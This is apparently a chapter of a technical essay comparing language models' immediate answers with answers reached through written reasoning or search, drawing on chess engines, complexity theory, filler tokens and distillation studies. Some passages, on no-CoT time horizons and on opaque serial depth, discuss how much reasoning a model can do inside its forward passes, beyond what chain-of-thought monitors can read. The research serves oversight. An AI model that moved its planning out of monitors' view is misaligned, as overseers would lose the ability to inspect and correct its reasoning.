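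We can't compare the differences across all five rows, because they come from three rating scales and very different amounts of search. Stockfish has its own evaluation network, so the transformer's 412-point difference is between a student and its teacher, while each of the other rows compares one system with itself.

Small errors also add up over a whole game. In Go each player often makes a hundred moves or more, so a network that is slightly worse on each move will nearly always lose. An Elo difference of 2,130 therefore doesn't mean that the raw network's typical move is terrible.

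The size of the gap also depends on how we read the network's answer. AlphaZero's rating of 1,777 comes from its move probabilities. If the program instead evaluates the position after each legal move and picks the best, with no further lookahead, the rating rises to 1,992, which closes 215 points of the 693-point gap. The same change closes 126 points of Leela's 566-point gap.

### How the gap depends on the search

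Braun trained a small chess network for two and a half days on one machine with eight graphics processors, and then tested it with increasing amounts of search. Its rating was 1,658 without search, 2,456 with 100 simulations per move, 2,925 with 1,000, 3,114 with 10,000 and 3,251 with 100,000. The first 100 simulations gave half of the total improvement, and each further factor of ten gave less than the last. (For one budget, the estimates from two opponents differ by 128 points, so these figures are approximate.)

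The rating was still rising at the largest budget, and perfect play would be stronger still, so the measured gap is probably too small, as it is with an unfinished search in a variational autoencoder. The searches that produced the network's training targets used 300 to 800 simulations. With budgets around that size, the program was already 800 to 1,270 points better than the network alone, so testing against much deeper searches than the network learned from explains only part of the gap.

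Better networks have improved play both with and without search. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer that treats each square as a token and learns from the visit counts of Leela's searches. Putting this architecture into Leela raised its rating with search by over 100 Elo points. The released network is rated about 2,374 without search, and *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) calls it the strongest searchless chess network.

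Miłosz and colleagues then trained this network further on games that it played without search. Learning to imitate a search might prepare a network poorly for playing without one, because a search can safely explore moves that a single pass should reject. The highest-rated version gained only 16.6 points, with a margin of error of 8.3, and selecting it from many configurations inflates that figure. In this experiment, at least, the mismatch between training and play explained little of the shortfall.

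They also warn against reading the ratings as human titles. The 270-million-parameter transformer of Ruoss and colleagues is rated 2,895 against people in fast online games, which is grandmaster level there, but only 2,299 against other programs. Puzzle scores are also an unreliable measure of playing strength. That transformer solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles and AlphaZero with search solved 95.6%, although their tournament ratings differ by 171 points. When Miłosz and colleagues trained the stronger network on puzzles alone, its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its rating fell by 258 points.

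The network's accuracy also falls as the winning line gets longer. It solves 99.9% of puzzles with a forced mate in one move, 77.2% with a mate in four and 58.0% with a mate in five. Some of this decline is because the network has to get every move right. After a correct first move, a mate in five becomes a mate in four. If the remaining puzzle is typical of mates in four, the network finds the first move of a mate in five about 75% of the time ($0.580/0.772$), still far below its 99.9% on mates in one.

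### Language models stopped partway

We can draw the same kind of curve for a language model by interrupting its reasoning. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) did this with the open-weight model Qwen3-14B in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*. They let the model reason up to a fixed token limit, closed the reasoning block, and read off the probability of each answer letter. If the model finished before the limit, they kept its answer. When the limit is zero, this is a single pass in the strict sense, because each answer is one letter.

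On 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question across many academic subjects, the results were:

| Reasoning tokens allowed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50.4% |
| 512 | 60.0% |
| 2,048 | 70.8% |
| 8,192 | 76.6% |
| no limit | 76.8% |

The difference of 26.4 percentage points counts as a gap in our sense because the model and the questions stay the same. About three quarters of it had closed after 2,048 tokens. Unlike the chess curve, this one flattens out, mostly because the model stops reasoning on its own. The flattening doesn't show that the model has reached the best possible answer, which on most of these questions would be the correct one.

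Carlon and colleagues checked whether the content of the reasoning mattered. When they gave the model reasoning of the same length from a different question, accuracy fell by 17.8 points compared with the proper reasoning, averaged over budgets. Shuffled or random tokens did less harm than another question's reasoning, but they were also worse than the original. (Whether meaningless extra tokens can help at all is a matter for the next section.)

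More reasoning does not reliably correct a bad start. When Carlon and colleagues had the model continue at length from partial traces that had led to a wrong answer, it reached the right answer in 26.5% to 38.2% of cases, depending on the test and the stopping point. Between 35.8% and 55.8% of the continuations still ended with the original wrong answer. This resembles the gradient search that couldn't move the bell curve off the smaller of two peaks, although no computed gradient holds a language model in place.

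The curve also changes with the instructions, so a gap measured at a fixed budget depends partly on the prompt. In a separate set of runs, asking the model to reason concisely and settle on a usable answer early raised accuracy at 512 tokens from 59.7% to 63.5%. Part of the improvement came from finishing sooner, since the share of questions with a correct, completed answer by that point rose from 18.2% to 31.9%. But among pairs of runs where neither had finished, accuracy was still 2.7 points higher with the instruction. At 2,048 tokens, the instruction's effect on accuracy was unclear.

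### Accuracy at a deadline and probability on the correct answer

A model can give more correct answers by a deadline while assigning the correct answers less probability on average. Carlon and colleagues found this in gpt-oss, a family of open-weight models from OpenAI with low, medium and high reasoning effort settings. They compared completed runs at low or medium effort with high-effort runs cut off at the same length. The completed runs were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate across eight comparisons (two models, two tests and the two lower settings).

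At a fixed cut-off of 512 tokens, the lower-effort runs did better mainly because they had already finished on some questions where the high-effort runs had not. Where both were still reasoning, the differences were small and mixed. High effort can also be more accurate if it is allowed to finish, so the better setting depends on the cut-off.

The log loss, which is the average of $-\ln$ of the probability on the correct answer, was lower for the interrupted high-effort runs than for the completed lower-effort runs in all eight comparisons. A completed trace tends to put almost all the probability on one letter. In each comparison, at least 20.9% of the completed runs gave the correct option a probability below 0.0001. Each of those runs has a loss of at least $-\ln 0.0001$, or 9.2 nats, so together they add at least 1.9 nats to the average. Questions on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science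 test in the study, have four options, so giving each option a probability of 0.25 would produce a loss of only $\ln 4$, or 1.39 nats. The completed runs therefore had a higher log loss than an even guess, even though they were much more accurate than the interrupted ones.

Another measure, the Brier score, uses squared errors and so limits the penalty for a confident mistake. The completed runs had better Brier scores in seven of the eight comparisons. The two measures disagree because of the confident mistakes.

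These probabilities come from the end of one trace, though, while the reasoned distribution averages over many. A single trace can therefore make reasoning look much worse than the average would. For the same reason, we need the probabilities from many traces per question to convert the 26.4 points on MMLU-Pro into nats.

### Time horizons without reasoning

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould, Woodruff and several other researchers, estimates how long a task a model can do without writing out a chain of thought (CoT). It extends earlier work by Ryan Greenblatt, who is also a coauthor. The researchers were interested in safety, because developers can read a written chain of thought for signs of dangerous planning but can't easily inspect reasoning that takes place inside forward passes.

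The study tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, tool use and safety-related tasks. Prompts and restrictions on the output format kept the models from writing any reasoning before the answer. The main trend is based on questions with short answers, which need only a few passes, so it comes close to measuring single-pass ability in the strict sense. The full set also includes longer answers and tasks with many turns, where a model could include some reasoning in its output, for example as comments in a program.

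For each model, they fitted a logistic curve to its success rate as a function of $t$, the time a person needs for the question:

$$\frac{P(\text{success})}{1 - P(\text{success})} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{b},$$

where $b$ sets how steeply success declines. The time horizon is $h$, the value of $t$ at which the model succeeds half the time. If $h$ is three minutes and $b$ is 0.5, for instance, the model will also solve a third of the questions that take people twelve minutes, and fail on a third of those that take 45 seconds. So a time horizon is far from a sharp limit.

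GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes. Across the models, the horizon doubled every 373 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. Ward and colleagues extrapolate to about seven minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030, which assumes that the trend will continue for years, although the doubling time is very uncertain.

The human times are the weakest part of the measurement. Some benchmarks came with measured times, and the researchers ran small trials for others. For the rest, they used estimates from a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, prompted with examples of human times. Using only the questions with measured times gives almost the same doubling time, 349 days, but widens the interval to between 166 and 1,883 days. Readers also noticed that only one of the benchmarks behind the main trend had questions that take people more than half an hour. Adding the longer tasks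 or leaving out any one benchmark did not change the trend much.

Memorization is another problem. A question may take a person three minutes because it requires several steps, or because it requires a fact that the person has to work out and the model has stored. The benchmarks include some factual recall, so the horizon partly reflects how much the models have memorized. Ward and colleagues argue that it still tracks reasoning well because many of the questions depend heavily on reasoning, but they acknowledge that it is imperfect. The estimates could also be too low, since models that normally reason at length may do unusually badly when forced to answer at once. For this reason, they describe their estimates as a lower bound.

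### Counting another model's reasoning tokens

Their second measure of difficulty uses reasoning tokens instead of human times. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini attempted each question eight times, and they took the number of reasoning tokens in its shortest successful attempt as the question's difficulty. They dropped questions it failed all eight times, then fitted the same kind of curve with tokens in place of minutes.

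GPT-5.5 reached a horizon of about 1,500 tokens, meaning that without written reasoning it answers half of the questions for which o3-mini needs that many tokens. This horizon doubled every 437 days, with an interval of 341 to 571 days. The interval is narrower than the one for human times, but it excludes uncertainty in the token counts.

Lucky guesses could make some questions look easier than they are. On a question with four options, eight random guesses include at least one correct answer 90% of the time ($1 - 0.75^8$). The difficulty recorded for a hard multiple-choice question might then be the length of a lucky attempt. Dropping the unsolved questions also removes some of the hardest ones, although Ward and colleagues report that the models rarely solved these without reasoning.

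The token horizon is an appealing measure of amortization because it shows how much of one model's written work another model can replace with computation inside its passes. Both horizons measure only single-pass ability, though. Measuring the gap would also require GPT-5.5's own performance on the same questions when it is allowed to reason. If the token horizon doubles, the gap might shrink, stay the same or grow, depending on how much the reasoned answers improve over the same period.

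The trend for models that reason suggests that the gap between single-pass and reasoned answers has grown. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, reported that the horizon doubled every 182 days on software tasks where models could write out their reasoning. At that rate, it grows about sixteenfold in two years, while the single-pass horizon, which doubles every 373 days, grows about fourfold. Ward and colleagues attribute the difference to written reasoning, which they say has produced most gains in capability since GPT-4. METR has since reported faster growth for recent models, which would widen the difference. However, the two trends use different tasks, and METR's models could also run programs and react to the results, so written reasoning may not account for all of the faster growth.

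## Is the shortfall a limit of depth or of training?

An encoder can miss the best answer because its input lacks something, because its architecture can't compute the answer, or because training didn't find the right weights. For a language model as a whole, we can usually rule out a missing input. A chain of thought written without tools adds no new information, since the model works from the same question and weights as when it answers at once. That leaves training and the architecture, where the obvious candidate is depth, since the number of layers is fixed.

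### What a fixed number of layers rules out

Complexity theorists study this question by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. The depth of a circuit is the length of its longest path from input to output. The class TC$^0$ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve for inputs of every length, using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, with a number of gates that grows only polynomially. (A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1.)

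In their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) describe a proof that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC$^0$ if it writes no intermediate steps and stores each number with about $\log n$ bits for an input of $n$ tokens. The proof builds a small circuit for each part of each layer and joins them. The number of layers is constant, so the depth of the whole circuit is constant too. The circuit uses majority gates because attention averages over many positions.

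This bound only matters if interesting problems lie outside TC$^0$, and nobody has proved that they do. It is still unknown whether TC$^0$ equals PTIME, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. If it does, the bound excludes none of those problems, but most theorists believe that PTIME is much larger.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that rests on a more specific conjecture, that TC$^0$ is smaller than NC$^1$. (NC$^1$ is the class of problems that circuits with two-input gates can solve in a depth proportional to $\log n$.) A prompt lists a series of shuffles of five cups in a row and asks where each cup ends up. A model with a chain of thought can write down the arrangement after each shuffle. If the conjecture is true, no transformer of fixed depth can solve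 the problem for lists of every length without a chain of thought. *Let Me Think!* (2025) gives another example, deciding whether any path connects two points in a graph, that also depends on a standard conjecture of this kind.

Written steps extend what a transformer can do if there are enough of them. With about $\log n$ steps, it stays within TC$^0$. With polynomially many, it can solve exactly the problems in PTIME, as Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. In proofs of this kind, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which moves along a tape and reads and writes one symbol at a time. Each written token records one step of the machine. To find the current symbol, a pass adds up the earlier moves to get the machine's position, finds the machine's last visit there, and reads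 the symbol it wrote. The theorem uses an idealized form of attention and proves that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them.

An extra layer can add more computational power than an extra written step. According to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), transformers with a number of layers that grows as $\log n$ can solve problems that are probably outside TC$^0$, while $\log n$ written steps are not enough. This makes sense because a written step passes on only one token, while a layer updates thousands of numbers at every position.

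All of these theorems concern inputs of growing length. For inputs up to any fixed length, a shallow but enormous circuit could store every answer, so the theorems can't prove that a particular model must fail on a particular question. In 2024, Chen, Peng and Wu proved, without relying on any conjecture, that a transformer with $L$ layers can't apply $L$ functions one after another when the prompt is long enough. Kurtulush (2026) calculated in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* that for Qwen-2.5-7B, an open-weight model with 28 layers, the prompt has to be about $10^{10^{34}}$ tokens long.

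### Following pointers

Suppose we write a prompt that lists a thousand numbered boxes, each containing the number of another box, and ask where we end up after $k$ hops from box 1. If box 1 contains 4, box 4 contains 2, box 2 contains 5 and box 5 contains 3, then four hops take us to box 3.

The straightforward method makes one hop per layer and needs $k$ layers. Repeated doubling needs far fewer. In the first layer, the network replaces the number on every slip with the number that is two hops away, all in parallel. Box 1 now leads directly to box 2, and box 2 to box 3. The second layer does the same with the new slips, so box 1 leads to box 3, four hops away. Each layer doubles the distance, so ten layers cover 1,024 hops and twenty cover a million. (If $k$ isn't a power of two, the network can combine jumps of different lengths.)

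Suppose that a model with 60 layers has learned only the slow method. It will fail beyond about 60 hops unless it can write out each hop. The same 60 layers would be more than enough with doubling, so the failure isn't a limit of depth, though it looks like one. The length of a chain of reasoning shows how many steps the model's written method takes, which may be more than the problem needs.

The five cups are a similar case. The order of the shuffles matters, but the network can combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A thousand shuffles take ten rounds. No fixed number of layers is enough for lists of every length if the conjecture is true, but a modern model may well have enough for any list that people would give it.

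Doubling needs more positions in the prompt than the slow method. Attention only carries information from earlier positions to later ones, so information from a box late in the list can't reach a box that comes before it. One remedy is to put several copies of the list in the prompt, so that each copy can use the slips in the copy before it. Ten layers and eleven copies are then enough for 1,024 hops. A model with plenty of layers could therefore still fail because it has too few positions.

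Some problems probably have no such shortcut. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, mention planning in Markov decision processes, where an agent chooses a series of actions with partly random results. If widely believed conjectures hold, no circuit with a depth of about $\log n$ can solve this problem in general.

### Opaque serial depth

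Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind use "opaque serial depth" to measure how much sequential computation a model can do without writing anything people can read. It is the length of the longest path through the computation that doesn't pass through a readable step, such as a written token.

The depth is the number of steps in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function as the network. Each operation in the circuit takes at most two numbers, and operations that don't depend on each other can happen in the same step. Multiplying four inputs by their weights therefore takes one step. Adding the four products takes two more, because the circuit can add two pairs at once and then add the results. In general, adding $n$ numbers takes about $\log_2 n$ steps. Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit, so the published depths are upper bounds. For the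 Gemma 3 models, they range from 4,490 for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, refine the definition of a readable step and give a simple formula for a standard transformer:

$$\text{depth} \approx L\,\big(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\big),$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ the width (how many numbers represent each token) and $S$ the length of the text. A model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of $60 \times (52 + 17 + 17)$, or 5,160. Doubling the number of layers doubles the depth, while doubling the width adds less than 5%. These steps are elementary operations such as additions, so a depth of 5,160 is a long way from 5,160 steps of reasoning.

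Developers can calculate the measure before training because it depends on the model's design. For the same reason, it can't show how much of the available depth a trained model uses. Sheffield and colleagues discuss methods that train a model to do several steps of its reasoning in one pass. These methods leave the depth unchanged, even when they greatly improve the model's immediate answers. But architectures that run the same layers repeatedly, or feed back hidden states instead of written tokens, can increase the depth many times over.

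Single-pass ability has improved faster than depth in recent years. Sheffield and colleagues find that depth has grown slowly in open-weight models, and they quote OpenAI's chief scientist, who put the depth of the company's current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, within a factor of two of GPT-4's. At the rate Ward and colleagues measured, the no-reasoning time horizon grows nearly eightfold in three years, and it still triples at the slow end of their confidence interval.

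This suggests that much of the improvement came from other sources, such as more parameters and better training. The comparison is loose, though, because doubling the depth needn't double the length of the tasks a model can do. In the pointer problem with repeated doubling, for example, twice the depth would square the number of hops.

### Accuracy and the number of steps

Kurtulush tested more directly whether single passes fail on problems with more steps, by comparing immediate and reasoned answers from Qwen-2.5-7B, Qwen-2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-8B. The test used 800 questions each from GSM8K, MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice school science questions), plus the 164 programming problems in HumanEval.

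For immediate answers, the prompt asked for the answer directly and a cap limited the output to 32 tokens (64 on MATH and 256 on HumanEval). For reasoned answers, the models could write up to 2,048 tokens. The caps don't enforce a strict single pass, because a model could fit a short calculation into 32 tokens and a whole function into 256.

Reasoning raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points on GSM8K and by 55 to 68 on MATH. On MMLU and ARC-Challenge, it changed accuracy by at most 4.6 points. It did not lower accuracy on these two tests, contrary to Kurtulush's prediction. On HumanEval, it raised the 32B model's accuracy by 23.2 points but lowered the 7B model's by 28.7, for reasons that remain unclear.

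The study then sorted the mathematics problems by number of steps, counting equations for MATH and calculator steps for GSM8K. For Qwen-2.5-32B, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Steps | MATH, immediate | MATH, reasoned | GSM8K, immediate | GSM8K, reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.5 | 88.3 | 54.2 | 97.9 |
| 2–3 | 31.0 | 88.4 | 53.8 | 94.8 |
| 4–6 | 21.7 | 85.1 | 18.0 | 91.5 |
| 7 or more | 15.4 | 82.7 | 7.1 | 92.9 |

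Immediate answers get much worse as the number of steps rises, while reasoned answers barely change. The last GSM8K row contains only 14 problems, so 7.1% is a single correct answer. Kurtulush reports the same pattern for HumanEval, but those figures imply an overall accuracy of about 16% for immediate answers, while the paper's main results give 62.2%. We can't rely on the HumanEval pattern until someone resolves this discrepancy.

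Memorized questions don't explain the pattern on GSM8K. When Kurtulush repeated the test with new names and numbers in the problems, the gap between immediate and reasoned answers was still 60 to 65 points.

The decline is consistent with a limit of depth, but also with other explanations. Each label is the number of steps in a written solution, and some of those steps can be done in parallel. For example, finding the total price of three apples, four pears and five plums takes three multiplications and two additions, but the multiplications don't depend on one another. Errors also accumulate, so a network that gets each step right 90% of the time will get a six-step problem right only about 53% of the time, however many layers it has.

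Kurtulush also points out that reasoning gives the model more computation as well as a place to store intermediate results, and that the experiment can't separate the two. The near-zero effect on MMLU and ARC-Challenge is hard to interpret too, because the models may have seen those questions in training, and on ARC-Challenge their immediate answers were already 82% to 95% correct.

The number of layers doesn't predict which model does best without reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and Qwen-2.5-7B has 28, but Llama scored 13.8% on GSM8K to Qwen's 23.1%, and 4.7% on MATH to Qwen's 16.8%. The two models differ in other ways, including their training, so this is weak evidence. Nobody retrained the models to answer without reasoning, so the study can't show how much better the same architectures could do.

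### Filler tokens and repeated questions

Inserting meaningless filler tokens, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer gives a model more computation without more depth. Each layer can compute at the added positions, and later positions can attend to the results. The model processes the filler tokens in parallel, so the number of layers between question and answer stays the same.

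In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained small four-layer transformers on a task called 3SUM. The input is a list of tuples of digits, and the network has to decide whether any three tuples add up to zero in every place, ignoring carries. For instance, (7,5), (2,2) and (1,3) add up to (10,10), which counts as (0,0). A list of twelve tuples contains 220 triples. The network solved the task perfectly when it had filler tokens. Without them, its accuracy was low on the longer lists, even after five times as much training.

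The solution Pfau and colleagues had in mind uses the dots as a workspace. At each dot, one layer adds up one pair of tuples, and the next layer checks whether some third tuple completes the sum. They note that a polynomial number of filler tokens can't let a transformer solve problems outside TC$^0$, because its depth is still constant, but they think the tokens let it solve more problems inside that class.

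The networks learned to use the dots when the training set also contained written solutions that listed every pair in a fixed order, since a network can do those additions in parallel. They didn't learn to use them from written solutions in which later steps depended on earlier results, as they do in most human reasoning. Pfau and colleagues therefore doubted that the language models of the time would benefit. Earlier tests of Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 had found no gain from filler.

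Later models do benefit from filler tokens. In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt reported in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens* (Redwood Research) that adding filler text, such as a row of numbers counting upward, raised the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on fairly easy competition mathematics from 45% to 51% when the model answered without written reasoning. Repeating the problem several times had a similar effect.

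Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found larger gains in two open-weight models. On small systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. On questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", DeepSeek V3 improved from 54% to 72%. Scrambled sequences helped less than dots or counting in order. But a Qwen model of similar scale gained a little on one task and nothing on addition.

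Brauer and colleagues looked inside the models to see how they used the filler. Without filler, the intermediate values of the equations appeared at the answer position, the early ones in lower layers and the later ones in higher layers. With filler, they followed the same layer order but were spread across the filler dots. In a written chain of thought, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. Filler computation therefore looks more like an ordinary single pass spread over more positions than like hidden step-by-step reasoning.

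They also replaced the stored results at the filler dots with those from another question with the same arithmetic but a different intermediate value. The answer that fitted the substituted value rose from about 236th to 15th in the model's ranking of possible outputs. The model gave this answer in only 6.4% of cases, but the shift is strong evidence that it uses what it computes at the dots. If the dots merely prompted more careful answers, the replacement should not have favoured that particular one.

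DeepSeek V3 gained 30 points on the equations with the same weights and number of layers. Depth therefore did not cause the wrong immediate answer on at least 30% of those questions.

Filler tokens and repetition don't work by supplying a missing input to the last position in a prompt, because that position can already attend to everything before it. Earlier positions can lack relevant input. If a long document comes before a question, the model has to process the document without knowing what the question will be.

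A second task in the study by Pfau and colleagues isolates this problem. The network has to count pairs of tuples that add up to zero, but every digit in the input is shifted, and only the last token specifies which of ten patterns of shifts applies. The network failed without filler. When the input appeared again after the last token, the network could undo the shifts and reached 94% accuracy. Similarly, in Margossian and Blei's saw time series, an encoder succeeded once it also received the previous observation.

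For ordinary mathematics problems, it is harder to tell whether the benefit comes from extra room for computation or from positions that can attend to the whole question. Dots help without repeating any of the question, so the benefit doesn't depend on repeating the words. But dots placed after the question provide both the extra room and the complete view. A reader of the Redwood Research post predicted that filler placed before the question wouldn't help, because those positions can't attend to anything that comes later. Brauer and colleagues confirmed this, but the result doesn't separate the two explanations, since extra room is useless if it can't receive the question. A better test would repeat the question for a transformer in which all prompt positions can attend to one another. If repetition still helped, the benefit would come from the extra room.

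In either case, missing information does not cause an unavoidable loss, though it does for an encoder that never receives some of the data. The restriction on earlier positions makes the network less efficient, and we should count it as a limit of the architecture.

### Training the written steps away

We can test whether the architecture causes the shortfall by keeping it fixed and changing the training. If the network's immediate answers then match its reasoned ones on new questions, the architecture was capable of producing them. If they still fall short, the result is inconclusive, because a better training method might have succeeded.

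Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, ran an experiment of this kind. They first trained a model to write out its reasoning. For 12 × 34, it would write 48 + 360 and then the answer, with all the digits in reverse order. They then deleted the first token of the reasoning and continued training until the model could manage without it, deleted the next one, and so on, until only the answer remained. If $z_1, \dots, z_m$ are the tokens of the reasoning and $s$ of them are gone, the training loss is

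$$-\log P(y, z_{s+1}, \dots, z_m \mid x).$$

Deleting tokens too quickly made the results worse, and so did deleting them from the end instead of the beginning.

With this method, GPT-2 Small, which has only 117 million parameters, learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy without writing out the working, which had been about 246 tokens long. The same network scored 0% when Deng and colleagues trained it directly on questions and answers. Anyone who had tried only the direct method could easily have concluded that the problem needed more steps than one pass allows.

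A comparison between two training methods supports the same conclusion. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) trained a student to reproduce the hidden states of a teacher that wrote out its reasoning. With GPT-2 Small, that method reached 97% on four-digit multiplication but only 10% on five-digit multiplication. Removing the written steps one by one during training instead raised the five-digit score to 95%.

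The model produces these long answers digit by digit, lowest digit first, so they aren't strictly single-pass answers. The extra passes don't explain the improvement, because the directly trained model also had them and still failed.

On the word problems of GSM8K, where answers are typically two tokens long, the method closed only part of the gap:

| Model | Direct training | Steps removed gradually | Written reasoning |
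|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 13% | 30% | 41% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 17% | 35% | 44% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 28% | 31% | 74% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 51% | 68% |

For GPT-2 Small, at least 17 of the 28 points were due to training. The other 11 could be due to the architecture or to training that was still not good enough. Phi-3 has more than thirty times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small and reasons far better when it writes out its steps, but without written steps it ended up with almost the same accuracy. It would be odd if an architectural limit held both models to about 30%, so the training method is the likelier explanation for much of Phi-3's remaining gap.

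The method also failed to remove all the reasoning steps for eleven-digit multiplication with GPT-2 Small. With some of the steps left in, the model was over 70% accurate and four times as fast as with all of them. Deng and colleagues attribute the failure to the model's capacity. They may be right, but their experiment doesn't prove it, for the same reason that failure on five-digit multiplication in 2023 didn't prove a limit there.

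It's still unclear how far such gains generalize. The test problems were new, but they came from the same source as the training problems, and in each multiplication task both numbers had the same fixed number of digits. Deng and colleagues didn't test whether a model that had learned to skip the steps of one task would do better at another, and left other kinds of reasoning to future work.

Other researchers have trained models more broadly to answer quickly. Yu and others (2024), cited in *System1-Arena* (2026), distilled long reasoning outputs into models that answer directly. This resembles the training that would make $G_{\text{self}}$ an exact amortization gap, and the way AlphaGo Zero's network learned from its searches.

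*Reasoning on a Spectrum* (2025) used preference training to make versions of Llama and Mistral models that favoured either quick, intuitive answers or careful, step-by-step ones. The careful versions did better on all five arithmetic tests and nearly all symbolic ones. The quick versions did better on commonsense questions, where they beat the original models even when those used a chain of thought. Training toward quick answers evidently doesn't remove the need for written steps in arithmetic, at least with this method.

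*SO-Arena* (2026) found a similar division among models built to return decisions immediately. These models performed about as well as GPT-6 Luna, a reasoning model from OpenAI, on sentiment, common knowledge and ranking search results, but fell far behind on problems that required a derivation in several steps. The benchmark compares different networks, so it can't separate the effect of depth from that of training, but it shows which gaps developers have not yet closed.

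Some methods with similar aims don't test a single pass. *SIM-CoT* (2025) replaces written reasoning with a series of hidden steps and trains each step separately, so the model still works through a sequence of computations. *Amortized Latent Steering* (Egbuna, Gaur and colleagues) replaces a separate search over hidden states for each question with one correction computed in advance. This saves a lot of time and is literally amortization, but the correction guides the model as it generates a solution, which takes more than a single pass.

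Success on a single task also leaves open whether one network could learn every task. Deng and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small on about 808,000 examples of one size of multiplication, and the network could use all its weights for that task. A general language model has to use the same weights for arithmetic, law, chemistry and everything else. It might be able to learn any one of these tasks without written steps but lack the capacity to learn them all.

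## Which conclusions should single passes miss, and do they?

An encoder's errors follow a pattern, because training fits one set of weights to the average over all inputs. If a language model's immediate answers fall short for the same reason, we should be able to predict which questions they get wrong. Five predictions follow from how encoders work:

1. Training counts each kind of input in proportion to how often it occurs. Immediate answers should therefore be worse on rare kinds of question than on common ones that take the same work.
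2. An encoder that can't separate two cases outputs a compromise close to the commoner one, so wrong answers should lean toward the typical case.
3. The weights are the same for every input, so similar questions should share the same error, and asking again shouldn't remove it.
4. Training does not fix the output for a kind of input that never occurs. Immediate answers should therefore miss conclusions that join facts from separate texts.
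5. Encoders tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so immediate answers should be wrong where a small change in the question reverses the answer.

A small calculation gives the first two predictions. Suppose 90% of inputs need an output of 0 and 10% need an output of 1, and a weak encoder has to output the same number for both. Under squared error, the best number is 0.1. The loss is 0.01 on the common inputs and 0.81 on the rare ones, although neither kind is harder than the other. A stronger encoder would separate the two cases, so the predictions apply only where a network still makes mistakes.

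Too few layers would cause some of the same failures, so the most useful tests are those where a shortage of layers would produce different results from a shortage of training.

### Rare versions of a common task

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, tested the effect of rarity by giving GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 common and uncommon versions of the same tasks. One task was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A shift of 13 turns "Stay here!" into "Fgnl urer!". All 25 shifts need the same operations, but three are much more common online: 1, 3 (which Julius Caesar used) and 13 (a convention on message boards).

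The prompt named the shift and gave an example, and the models then decoded 100 ordinary sentences for each shift. GPT-4 was right 82% of the time with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and at least 50% with a shift of 13. With every other shift it scored below 3%. A shift of 2 is hardly more work than a shift of 1, but GPT-4's accuracy on it was 2%. (Frequency doesn't explain everything, since 13 was the most common shift in the web text that McCoy and colleagues counted, and GPT-4 did better on 1 and 3.)

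GPT-4's results on other tasks were:

| Task | Common version | Rare version |
|---|---|---|
| Make a word from the letters of other words | first letters: 76% | second letters: 3% |
| Apply a linear function | $\frac{9}{5}x + 32$: 33% | $\frac{7}{5}x + 31$: 0% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | usual ending, "-ay": 39% | invented ending, "-uv": 13% |
| Sort words | alphabetical: 80% | reverse alphabetical: 32% |
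| Sort numbers | ascending: 82% | descending: 80% |

The common linear function converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. The last two rows control for the difficulty of reversing an order. Alphabetical order is about 150 times as common in web text as reverse alphabetical order, while the two orders for numbers are about equally common. GPT-4 had trouble with the reversed order only for words, so reversing an order isn't hard in itself.

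A shortage of layers can't easily explain these differences, because the common and rare versions need the same number of steps. Web pages contain many pairs of Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures, so the model may partly be recalling answers to the common version instead of computing them. Recalling them would also reuse earlier work.

These experiments measure the accuracy of immediate answers, though, not how much reasoning would improve them. The same network generates the reasoning, so its written steps might also be less accurate on a rare cipher, but McCoy and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a chain of thought substantially improved accuracy on a task like the acronym one. Many of the answers are also whole sentences, which take many passes to generate. Both models date from 2023, so the results are evidence of a pattern but don't show what current models can do.

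### The pull toward likely answers

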